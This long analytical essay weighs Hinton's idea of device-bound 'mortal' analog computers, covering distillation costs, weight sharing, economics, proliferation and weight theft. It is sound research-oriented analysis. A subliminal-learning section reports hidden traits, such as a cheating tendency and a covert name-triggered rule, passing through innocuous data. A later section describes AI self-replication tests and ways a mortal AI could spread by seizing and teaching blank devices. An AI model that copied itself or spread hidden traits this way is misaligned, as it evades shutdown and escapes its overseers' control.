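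Published experiments with analog hardware have used digital teachers. *Noisy Machines* (2020) trained networks to tolerate the noise of analog chips by having them imitate a noise-free version, a method called distillation. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) used distillation in a similar way for analog in-memory computing, with a temperature of 10 and 75% of the loss coming from the teacher. It found distillation most useful for networks with many possible outputs, such as language models with large vocabularies. Both studies support the idea that a student can learn from a teacher whose arithmetic is more exact than its own. In Hinton's proposal the teacher would be analog too, so the student would also have to cope with the teacher's noise, which neither study tested.

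### How many sentences is a trillion weights?

Hinton thinks teaching by example is slow because so little information passes between teacher and student. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that a sentence contains "maybe 100 bits" and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second, while digital copies of the same network exchange trillions.

A trillion 16-bit weights take up 16 trillion bits. At 100 bits per sentence, that is 160 billion sentences. A person conveying 10 bits a second would need about 50,000 years to say them all. A data link carrying 400 billion bits a second could send the weights themselves in 40 seconds.

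The arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much teaching a device needs. A network with random weights also takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits but contains no knowledge. Mythic's conversion to 8-bit weights removes three-quarters of a network's bits but far less of its knowledge. The student's weights can also differ from the teacher's, as long as they give similar answers.

Even taken at face value, 160 billion sentences is a normal amount of text for training a language model, though no person could read that much. At 20 tokens each, the sentences come to 3.2 trillion tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, which would be 20 trillion tokens for a trillion-weight model. The student would therefore be trained on about a sixth as much text as an ordinary model of its size.

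A teacher can also give its student much more information than a sentence contains. At each position in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the teacher can share all of these probabilities. The Pythia models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Naming one token takes at most 16 bits, but listing the probabilities of all of them at 16 bits each takes about 800,000. A 20-token sentence would then come with about 16 million bits, so 1.6 × 10¹³ bits would take about one million sentences instead of 160 billion.

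That answer is no more reliable than the first. Most of the probabilities are close to zero, and they are not independent, because the model calculates them all from a much smaller set of internal signals. The two ways of counting bits are both reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of 160,000, so neither can be used to predict how long teaching will take.

Experiments confirm that probabilities can carry knowledge that the chosen words leave out. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network that turned four whole numbers into four others. This teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary requests, and the researchers discarded any examples containing digits or words used in the prediction task. One student learned to match the probabilities of the teacher's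 32 most likely tokens at each position. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. Another student, trained only on the tokens the teacher had chosen, explained none of it.

This was an extreme test, since the texts had nothing to do with the skill, and both students began as copies of the same model as the teacher. Text alone was enough for a skill the student already partly had. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests, a student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A mortal teacher would normally demonstrate the skill it was teaching, which should make words more useful than they were here.

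### What distillation costs

Busbridge and colleagues measured the costs and benefits of distillation in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. A network needs about two operations per weight to process a token, and about six to learn from it. If a teacher with N_T weights already exists, the cost of training a student with N_S weights on D tokens is therefore roughly:

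6 × N_S × D + 2 × N_T × D

The first term is the computation used to train the student, and the second is the computation used to produce the teacher's probabilities. The researchers used a more exact formula for small models. If the two models are the same size, distillation takes a third more computation per token than ordinary training. If the teacher has ten times as many weights as the student, distillation takes more than four times as much. Distillation saves computation only if the student can learn from considerably fewer tokens.

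When a teacher already existed, distillation produced better students than ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training did just as well. If somebody first had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was always the better choice. In *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), Boix-Adserà proves that distillation can require far fewer resources than learning from scratch. However, the paper's method for turning a network into a simple decision tree reads the network's trained weights, which might be impossible with a mortal teacher.

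An ageing mortal computer would meet one of the conditions for distillation, because it would already have been trained for its own work. But Busbridge and colleagues found that students had more difficulty imitating better teachers, and that past a certain point, improving the teacher made the student worse. This "capacity gap" depends on both the size of each model and how well it can learn. It would be a problem for a toaster learning from a data centre's best model, but probably less of a problem for a device learning from an older device of the same kind.

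The teacher also doesn't have to be present. Busbridge and colleagues consider storing a teacher's outputs and reusing them for later students. They do not discuss mortal computers, but the same method could let some of a device's knowledge outlive it. If its owner recorded the 32 most likely tokens at each position, using 16 bits for each token's identity and 16 for its probability, the record for a trillion tokens would take 128 terabytes. Any later device could learn from it. The original weights would still be lost, but a digital file would preserve much of what they did, which makes the computation less mortal than Hinton's description suggests.

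### What the student misses

A student network can perform well without closely matching its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured both the student's accuracy and how often it gave the same answer as its teacher. For a small network classifying handwritten digits, a student of identical design agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time, given enough training examples. Agreement was far lower for a 56-layer network classifying photographs into 100 classes, even when the researchers added artificially generated images to the training data.

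The larger student had the same design as its teacher, so some set of weights would have matched the teacher perfectly. Training failed to find those weights, and the student disagreed with the teacher even about images both had seen during the student's training. This sometimes helped. When taught with fewer images, the student matched the teacher less closely but scored higher than the teacher on new photographs.

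For mortal computers, this suggests that skills would pass from one generation to the next more reliably than exact behaviour. An owner who had checked how a device responded in unusual situations would have to repeat the checks on its successor. Stanton and colleagues similarly note that a digital student model has to match its teacher closely to inherit properties such as robustness or realistic estimates of its own uncertainty.

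Mistakes would not necessarily build up over the generations. In Sana's interview *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, Hinton described training a network on handwritten digits, half of which had wrong labels. The network's error rate fell to 5% or less, because the correct labels formed a pattern and the wrong ones didn't. He compared this to students who ignore half of what their advisor tells them and end up smarter than the advisor. A student device could probably ignore a teacher's random errors in the same way, but it would be more likely to copy consistent errors, such as those caused by a faulty part, because they would form a pattern too.

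### Traits nobody meant to teach

Distillation can also pass on traits that do not appear in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than such numbers and train a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then says "cat" far more often than before when asked to name its favourite animal.

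The effect is easiest to explain when the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ. Suppose the teacher's new trait changes its weights by a small amount εΔ, where Δ is a direction and ε a distance. If f(x) is the output for input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ε∇f(x)·Δ. One training step towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights by:

ηε(∇f(x)·Δ) ∇f(x)

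The part of this movement that lies along Δ is proportional to (∇f(x)·Δ)², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. This is why the trait can pass to the student through lessons about numbers. If the student started with different weights, or its parts responded differently, its ∇f would differ from the teacher's. The square would become a product of two different numbers, which could be positive or negative, so the student might move towards the teacher's weights or away from them.

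Tang and colleagues tested how much of this common starting point is necessary, using small language models that their developers had trained several times with different starting weights or with the data in a different order. For each combination, they counted how many students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The results for models of the same design were:

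| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every comparison student | Median increase in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred even between models of different designs, so transfer does not require identical starting weights. But the typical effect was more than 40 times larger within the same model than between models with neither property in common. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal signals, and much of that direction is specific to the model, so another model's outputs reveal it less reliably.

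Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues concluded that it was a side effect of training only small adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected this conclusion by adjusting the learning rate for each adapter size. Smaller adapters then produced more transfer, and training all the weights also worked but needed far more data. With about 26,000 number sequences, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained every weight of a small model, so the effect isn't limited to adapters, though it depends heavily on how the student is trained.

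Traits other than favourite animals can also be passed on this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student model that picked up a hidden rule from number sequences. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts that contained a woman's name and on none that contained a man's. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a chess task, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

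None of these studies used analog devices, so any implications for mortal computers are inferred. Two devices that had each learned from scratch would have different weights and different physics, so hidden traits should pass between them weakly, if at all. Two devices programmed from the same digital master copy would start out much more alike, and a trait that one acquired later might pass to the other through lessons that seem harmless. A truly mortal computer, which learns from scratch, could therefore have some protection against hidden traits, but none against bad habits that its teacher displays openly.

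### Why digital copies can learn faster

Identical digital models have a faster way to teach each other, which is weight sharing. Suppose K copies of a model start with the same weights, w. Each copy looks at different data and calculates its own gradient, g. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change:

w ← w − (η/K)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

When copies of a model learn from different data and share their gradients, the result is the same as if one model had learned from all the data. This was already standard practice at Google by 2015. Hinton and colleagues describe an image-recognition network that had been training for about six months on 100 million pictures. Many copies worked on different batches and sent gradients to a central server, which returned updated weights.

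Mortal computers can't combine what they have learned by averaging their settings, because the same setting has a different effect on each device. For example, after training, device A has settings of 0.833 and 1.25, device B has 1.111 and 0.909, and both add their inputs correctly. Averaging gives both devices settings of 0.972 and 1.080. For inputs of 1 and −1, A now outputs 0.30 and B outputs −0.31, when both should output 0.

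If an engineer knew the gains, A and B could still pool what they learned by converting each weight change into the matching change in their own settings. To raise the first effective weight by 0.09, A would raise its setting by 0.075 and B would raise its setting by 0.1. Weight sharing is therefore impossible for the unmeasured devices Hinton has in mind, but not for every analog device.

Unmeasured devices could pool their answers instead. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different starting weights and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain. This is weak evidence that devices could combine different experiences, because all ten networks had learned from the same recordings. The researchers found that giving each network different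 data made little difference.

In his 2023 abstract for MIT, Hinton says weight sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a later interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average their updates. He also argues that backpropagation scales better than analog learning rules.

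Weight sharing is a great advantage, but a thousand copies do not make learning a thousand times faster. Each copy uses as much computation as a single model would. Averaging a thousand gradients reduces noise only about 32-fold (the square root of 1,000). Once the average gradient is fairly accurate, extra copies add little to each step. The copies mainly let a developer process an enormous amount of data in months instead of centuries.

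Hinton argues that digital copies can share what they learn, but so far developers have used this ability mostly during training, before anybody uses the model. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), the computer scientist Richard Sutton told a conference that most machine learning transfers existing human knowledge to static AI that does not keep learning. A million copies of such a model could each hold a conversation and learn nothing from it.

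### Huszár's two objections

In 2023, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, raised two objections to Hinton's case. He argued that AI models learn less from each interaction than people do, which offsets some of the advantage of having many copies. He also argued that researchers' failure so far to find a good learning rule for analog hardware is weak evidence that none exists.

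Rough numbers support his first objection. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million in 20 years. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets about 45,000 times as many. If it holds 5,000 times as much knowledge as the person, in line with Hinton's "thousands", it gained about a ninth as much from each word. This estimate leaves out everything the person learned by seeing and doing, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

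Hinton had made a similar point in a 2021 discussion transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Khipu 2021 Event Series in AI* (2021). He said that backpropagation is probably better than the brain at fitting knowledge into few connections, while the brain is very good at learning from little data. He put the brain's connections at 100 trillion and compared them with networks of a trillion. On this view, each system makes good use of what it has least of, which is experience for people and connections for digital models.

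AI models have become far more capable since 2023, but this does not settle whether they learn more from each example. The letter-counting teacher of Dubiński and colleagues, a 2026 model, took 39,600 labelled examples to raise its accuracy from 27.3% to more than 95%, while a child who can spell needs only a few. The comparison is a little unfair, because language models read text in chunks rather than letters, and this one had to answer with a number without writing out any steps. Still, the result gives little sign that models now learn as much from each example as people do.

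How much the difference matters has changed. Hinton concluded that digital systems would acquire more knowledge than people, and they can do that while learning inefficiently if they have enough data. In the Sana interview, he gave a reason they might not run out of data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used its own reasoning to work out better moves and then learned from them, and he expected language models to do something similar. Huszár's objection would be stronger where experience is scarce or slow to collect, such as in learning the habits of one household, which is also where a mortal device would probably work.

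His second objection looks stronger now than it did in 2023. Equilibrium propagation came close to matching backpropagation in Kerjan and colleagues' simulation, so the forward-forward algorithm's failure to keep up as models grew looks more like a weakness of one method than a limit on all of them. The brain is also evidence that a good learning rule exists, since it learns very well on imprecise hardware, but nobody knows what its rule is. In 2021 Hinton thought the brain was a Boltzmann machine, a kind of network that learns by comparing its activity with and without data, but in the later Sana interview he said he no longer believed this.

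Backpropagation still works better in practice than analog learning rules. Even if someone found an analog rule that worked just as well, digital models could still share weights, while analog devices whose individual physical properties hadn't been measured would have to pass on knowledge through examples.

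## Would device-bound models spread more slowly?

People can copy a portable model's file to another machine, but to get a second mortal computer they have to buy another device and then train or teach it. This takes longer, though it might still be cheaper, because Hinton expected the devices to cost very little.

### The price of one more model

Copying a portable model's weights costs almost nothing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, and *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) puts tape storage at about $10 per terabyte. Nearly all the cost of another copy is therefore the machine that runs it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that a graphics processor in constant use costs about $0.78 an hour, or about $20,500 over three years, of which about $2,100 is electricity.

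There is no real figure for a mortal computer, because nobody has built one that could do the same work. As an illustration, suppose one costs $1,000 to buy and uses $100 of electricity in three years, while a digital machine that does the same job costs $20,000 in all. If teaching the mortal computer costs T, it is cheaper when:

1,100 + T < 20,000

Teaching can therefore cost up to $18,900. Most of that allowance comes from the low purchase price, which is the least certain part of Hinton's proposal. If the mortal computer cost as much to build as the digital one but used no electricity, the energy savings would cover only about $2,000 of teaching. The research group Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $8.5 billion a year, and its inputs imply that electricity is only about 7% of this.

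The allowance also depends on how long each machine lasts. When a mortal computer fails, its owner has to pay for the teaching again, whereas the owner of a digital machine can load the file onto a new one. The table assumes that the digital machine costs $17,000 to buy and $1,000 a year to run, or about $6,700 a year if it lasts three years.

| Life of the mortal computer | Most that teaching can cost before digital is cheaper | Yearly cost if teaching costs $1,000 | Yearly cost if teaching costs $10,000 | Yearly cost if teaching costs $30,000 |
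|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | $5,600 | $2,000 | $11,000 | $31,000 |
| 3 years | $18,900 | $700 | $3,700 | $10,400 |
| 6 years | $38,800 | $370 | $1,900 | $5,200 |

Making the digital machine last longer has the opposite effect. If it lasts six years, which is a realistic possibility, it costs about $3,800 a year, and the allowance for teaching a three-year mortal computer falls from $18,900 to $10,400. Epoch AI's data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years, but $7 billion if it lasted seven.

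Digital machines can also be much cheaper than $20,000. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes running a 70-billion-parameter model on discarded Nvidia processors that cost $60 each, or $7,680 for a set of 128. The processors use a lot of electricity for the work they do, and over three years each token cost about 1.5 times as much as on a newer H100 system. But someone who only wants a working copy may care more about the purchase price than the cost per token.

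Updates further reduce how much each round of teaching can cost. The owner of a portable model can upgrade by loading a new file, but the owner of a mortal computer has to teach it again. If a new model came out every year, a device that lasts three years would need three rounds of teaching, and each could cost at most $6,300.

### What teaching might cost

Training every device from scratch would be far too expensive for a large language model. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* quotes an estimate of $5.576 million for one training run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and notes that this isn't the full cost. The estimate is 295 times the $18,900 allowance. A thousand portable copies would need one such run and $20 million of machines, while a thousand mortal computers that each needed their own run would cost about $5.6 billion.

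A mortal computer might be able to train itself at a much lower electricity cost, but training would still take time. At 10 tokens a second, a reasonable speed for a household appliance that talks, training on a trillion tokens would take about 3,200 years. At 100,000 tokens a second it would take 116 days. A device that lasts three years would then spend about a tenth of its life training, and would do no useful work during that time.

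Distillation could make the training data cheap. A 128-terabyte record of a teacher's probabilities for a trillion tokens would cost about $1,300 to keep on tape. Producing the record would cost more, but any number of students could use it. The cost of teaching each additional device would then be mostly the time, power and equipment used in training. If that came to $900 per device, a thousand mortal computers would cost $2 million including training, a tenth of the price of the digital machines.

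### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Barnett describes the release of a dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. If only a small group has received the weights, authorities might still stop them from spreading, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard. Even an unreleased model usually exists in several copies, because developers normally train it on many processors at once and save its weights at intervals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

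Running the files does not take a data centre either. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026) reports running a 480-gigabyte version of Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a single Nvidia machine at 17 tokens a second. MiniMax M2.7, a smaller open model, took up 108 gigabytes and ran at 30 tokens a second. It is among the models small enough for desktop computers with 128 to 256 gigabytes of memory.

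If models were strictly mortal, developers would have no useful file to publish, because one device's settings would work badly on another. A developer that regretted making a model could destroy the device. If an inspector could be sure that nobody had recorded the device's outputs or trained a student model from it, the inspector would then know that the model was gone, whereas this is impossible to establish for a portable model.

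The developer could still publish training data, a learning method or a record of a teacher's answers, and these would be as hard to withdraw as weights are now. But each person who downloaded them would have to train a device before using it. Thousands of people can start using released weights on the day they appear. If devices were instead trained from the published material at 100,000 tokens a second, the first working copies would appear almost four months after its release, and only among people with suitable hardware.

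### Models that copy themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent installing a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent must copy its weights, the program around them, and the software that runs both.

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic warned that small models might be only months from being able to copy themselves onto small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). In simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to do so (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers,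 Anthropic Warns*, 2026). Bonifacic, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), considers the threat less novel than the warning suggests. The tests are evidence that models can carry out the steps when some obstacles are removed, but they don't show that models can spread across well-defended machines.

Strict mortality would prevent an agent from copying its weights. To spread, a mortal AI would instead have to find a suitable blank device, gain control of it, and teach it.

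Device-bound models would spread far more slowly than portable ones. A one-terabyte portable model takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If every copy made another in that time, there would be about a thousand copies after a day, given enough machines. If each mortal copy took 116 days to teach one student, there would be eight copies after a year. A mortal AI could spread faster by sending the same recorded lessons to many blank devices at once, but it would still need the devices, and each would still take 116 days to train.

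A mortal AI might do better to leave analog hardware. With access to enough ordinary computers, it could train a portable student model to imitate it, and the student could then copy itself in the usual way. Training the student would be harder to hide than sending a file. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Distillation into a smaller student would need fewer processors than training a frontier model, but it would still be a substantial training run.

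A mortal AI could also still act over a network by sending messages, writing software or using somebody else's portable model. Portable models could still copy themselves, and mortal computers would reduce that danger only if they replaced portable models, which they might not do even if they became popular.

### Cheap devices in large numbers

A particular mortal model would spread slowly, but AI in general could still spread quickly if the devices were cheap. In the illustration, $20 million buys 1,000 digital machines, or 10,000 mortal ones if each costs $1,100 to buy and run and $900 to teach. A buyer who wanted AI in as many places as possible would choose the mortal ones.

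The supply of processors now limits how many AI models can run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply. Even so, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. Mortal computers would have to sell in very large numbers to add significantly to these totals. They could if manufacturers learned to grow them outside chip plants, which would also make them harder to regulate.

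A large population of such devices would be difficult to correct. Suppose 10,000 of them had learned a dangerous habit from the same teacher. The maker of a portable model could send every customer a new file, but the maker of the mortal devices would have to teach each one again and then test it separately, and some owners would probably never bring theirs in. If teaching a device still cost $900, reteaching all 10,000 would cost $9 million.

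The capabilities of these devices matter as much as their number. Ten thousand machines that recognise the sound of a worn bearing would be no reason for alarm. Mass deployment would be a proliferation problem only if cheap mortal devices could hold something like a capable language model. The analog networks that researchers have trained so far are nowhere near that capable.

### Who would buy one?

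People have doubted the commercial case from the beginning. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes a trade in which a mortal program can't naturally be copied to millions of computers but could save substantial energy. In a comment on *Hinton*, a 2023 post by the gears to ascension about Hinton's talk, nicky called this a bad trade unless mortal computers cost several orders of magnitude less than ordinary ones. Otherwise, nicky argued, being able to duplicate a model would be worth more than the savings. Nicky also struggled to think of any use that a traditional model wouldn't serve better and, in the long run, more cheaply.

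The $1,100 device would fail that test. The digital machine costs 18 times as much as the device alone and 10 times as much as the device with $900 of teaching, a difference of one order of magnitude. A buyer would get no backup and no quick updates, and might not be able to replace a broken device with one that behaved the same way. For a bank or hospital that has spent months checking a model, these drawbacks could easily outweigh a saving of $18,000 per machine.

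The stronger commercial objection is that a mortal device would compete with analog chips that run weights from a file, as well as with digital machines. The gears to ascension replied to nicky that the benefits Hinton wanted require only computing in memory, not mortality. If such an analog chip cost $1,500 over its life, including calibration, the allowance for teaching a mortal device would fall from $18,900 to $400.

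Chips with permanently fixed weights are another competitor. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building trained models directly into hardware and issuing new versions about once a year. It cites a chip from the startup Taalas with the language model Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. The chip reportedly runs the model about ten times as fast as a graphics processor, using about a tenth of the power. Chips with programmable analog memory have so far held fewer than 100 million parameters each, partly because the circuits for writing weights take up space. A chip with fixed weights can leave out those circuits, but a mortal computer needs them because it learns by changing its weights.

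Fixed chips have their own problem with updates. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip built for a single model as "obsolete the moment the model changes" and proposes fixing only the model's architecture so that new weights can still be loaded. This design gives up some efficiency to keep the weights replaceable, which suggests that buyers value portability. A mortal computer would be less wasteful than a fixed chip in one respect, since its owner could teach it a new model instead of discarding it.

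Companies may prefer to sell models that customers can't copy, because customers would then have to buy any replacement. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, point out that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, which is largely why leading developers sell access to their models and keep the weights private. They expect that once model designs stop changing so fast, companies could sell "brains as physical devices". But a company can get the same advantage by selling chips with the weights permanently built in and keeping the original file, so it has little reason to make the model itself mortal.

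The best reply to the objection is that some devices have to learn about their surroundings anyway. A sensor on a factory pump has to learn how that pump sounds when it is working properly, and a robot arm has to adjust to its own worn joints. A portable model needs this local learning too, so the comparison should count it for both kinds of device. If a mortal device needs an amount of training T, and local learning accounts for S of the training in either kind, the mortal device needs only T − S more than the portable one. For a simple sensor that learns everything it needs by listening to the pump for a week, the difference could be close to zero, and a replacement for a failed sensor would need another week of listening.

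Such devices also tend to have little power to spare, and Wright and colleagues note that the best models are too demanding for them. Ulmann and colleagues list edge computing, or processing data where a device collects it, as one use that suits analog computers. Analog weights can drift, so a chip loaded from a file may also need to keep learning locally, which would remove some of its advantage.

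This reply works best for small jobs. The more a device learns, the more its owner loses when it breaks. A company whose warehouse robot had two years of experience would want a backup, so it might choose a portable model with a small locally trained adapter and back up both. Sensors and simple controllers therefore look like a plausible market for mortal computers, while general-purpose assistants do not. If so, mortality would mostly slow the spread of models that few people worry about.

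### Keeping a digital teacher

A manufacturer of mortal computers would have to teach each device before selling it, and would probably use a digital model as the teacher. The model could run on as many machines as the factory needed, would never wear out, and could give every device the same lessons. An analog teacher would eventually fail, and its replacement might teach slightly different things.

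The teacher would be an ordinary file. An employee could copy it, the company could release it, or an AI agent could transfer it to another machine. Anyone who got it could run it on digital hardware, without a mortal computer. The devices in customers' homes would still be impossible to copy, but this would matter little if the file contained nearly everything they had learned.

A digital teacher could make AI spread faster than it does now. Someone with the file and $20 million could run 1,000 copies on digital machines or teach 10,000 blank mortal devices at the prices in the illustration. If those devices were destroyed, anyone with the file could still teach more.

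A manufacturer could delete the teacher after recording its outputs, but the recordings would also be portable. They would be larger and slower to use than weights, and a student would probably lose some of the teacher's abilities, but one successful digital student would be enough to make copying easy again. A digital student could also learn from a mortal device that had never had a digital teacher, if the device answered enough questions. The gears to ascension suggests combining this with a direct scan of the hardware, so that the copy starts out roughly right and then corrects its errors by imitating the original.

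Strict mortality would slow the spread of AI only if nobody kept a digital teacher or recordings, or later trained a portable student. A manufacturer would have to accept slower teaching and the permanent loss of its best models when their hardware failed. Its customers would gain almost nothing from this, so the manufacturer would probably need a legal or security reason to do it.

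## Would device-bound weights be harder to steal?

Security is the most obvious reason for a company to accept models that are lost when their hardware fails. A thief can get a model's capabilities in four ways: copying its file, taking the device, reading the weights out of the hardware, or training another model on its answers (distillation). Strict mortality leaves no file to copy and makes weights read out of the hardware less valuable. It offers little protection against theft of the whole device and almost none against distillation.

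### Copying the file or taking the device

Portable weights are most exposed once a model is in use. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that during training the weights keep changing and stay on a few closely controlled clusters. A finished model stays the same for long periods, and its developer often runs it in other companies' data centres. They cite earlier researchers who reconstructed models from data passing between a server's main processor and its AI processors.

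Encrypting the weights file protects it in storage and in transit, but a processor needs the decrypted weights to answer a question. Some recent Nvidia processors offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to prevent other software, including the data centre operator's, from accessing a running program. According to Jain and colleagues, this controls who can read the processor's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. It also adds roughly 10% to 20% to response times, so most developers run their models without it.

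A developer may not notice that somebody has copied a file, because the original is still there. The theft of a mortal computer would be much easier to notice, and the thief would get only one working model, but the owner would lose that model. If the maker sold the same kind of device to the public, a rival could buy one and study it instead of stealing it.

### Reading weights out of an analog chip

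Analog arrays are harder to protect than ordinary memory in one respect. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, explain that an array has to hold the true weights because it multiplies by its stored conductances. If the weights were encrypted, the chip would have to read out each one, decrypt it and multiply digitally, which would defeat the purpose of analog in-memory computing. Memristors also keep their settings without power, so a stolen chip still contains its model.

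Researchers treat reading out the weights as a realistic threat. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes how someone with physical access could recover individual weights from a memristor array, either directly or through the circuits around it. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) proposes scrambling the weights with a key and adding watermark columns. A watermark can help an owner prove that a stolen model is theirs, but it doesn't stop the thief from using the model.

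Blocking access to the weights may not be enough, because a chip's power use depends on what it is calculating. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) used power measurements to work out the type, order and size of a network's layers without prior knowledge of the network. This gives a thief the model's design but not its weights. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) cites work on extracting weights from power measurements, but that work concerned digital adding circuits, so it may not apply to arrays that add currents on a shared wire.

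A designer could make the weights harder to steal by leaving out the circuits that read them, but the owner needs those circuits to calibrate or copy the device, and would find it harder to repair without them.

Two years before Hinton introduced the name, Huang and colleagues proposed something close to mortal computation as a defence against theft. They simulated an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into ten categories and scores about 92% in ordinary software. Their chips differed in the converters that turn each column's current into a number by comparing it with a series of thresholds. Small manufacturing errors shift those thresholds, so a total of 12 might come out as 13. The researchers chose converters because an engineer can correct a memory cell by rewriting it, whereas a converter's errors stay the same after manufacture.

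They fine-tuned the weights for one chip's converters, which typically took one or two passes through 50,000 photographs. The network then scored about 91% on that chip. When they copied the weights exactly onto other simulated chips, the network scored between 40% and 70%. Guessing would score 10%, so the copies kept between 37% and 74% of the original's advantage over guessing.

This protection depended on using fairly poor converters. One common design has 31 comparators, whose errors partly cancel out. Another uses a single comparator repeatedly, so its errors tend to go in the same direction and do more damage. Huang and colleagues preferred the second design, with transistors small enough to vary a good deal but not so small that fine-tuning failed. If a manufacturer later improved its converters, the chips would be more accurate, but stolen weights would also be more useful.

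The simulated thief also didn't try fine-tuning the stolen weights for a new chip. A real thief with suitable photographs could do so, just as the owner had done for the first chip. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could also sell the weights as software, though they might work less well without the converters they were tuned for. Their network had started as a portable model, so most of what it had learned did not depend on one chip. Weights that a device had learned from scratch, on hardware whose wiring nobody knew, would probably be worth much less to a thief, but none of these studies tested that case.

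### A key that nobody stores

Device variation can also protect an ordinary portable model. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns manufacturing differences into a response that only one device can produce. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) describes a common kind that uses static memory, which most digital chips already contain. Each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and tiny mismatches between transistors bias most cells toward one value. The pattern across thousands of cells identifies the chip.

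Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, use a different PUF circuit, based on signal delays, to bind a model to one device:

1. The model's owner chooses an input for the PUF, called a challenge, and obtains the device's response to it.
2. The owner turns the response into a key, encrypts the weights with it, and sends the encrypted file along with the challenge.
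3. The device gives the challenge to its own PUF, produces the same key and decrypts the weights.

Only the right device would produce the right key. It doesn't have to store the key in permanent memory, so a thief who searches there won't find it.

The weakness is that responses change slightly with temperature, voltage and age, and a single wrong bit makes a key useless. If each bit of a 256-bit key had a 5% chance of being wrong, a typical attempt would get about 13 bits wrong, and the whole key would be right only about twice in a million attempts. If the device used 15 cells for each bit and corrected up to seven errors among them, the key would fail only about once in 20,000 attempts. That assumes the errors are independent, but a change in voltage can disturb many neighbouring bits at once. Pan and colleagues therefore spread neighbouring bits apart before correcting them, so that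 a burst of errors becomes a few scattered ones.

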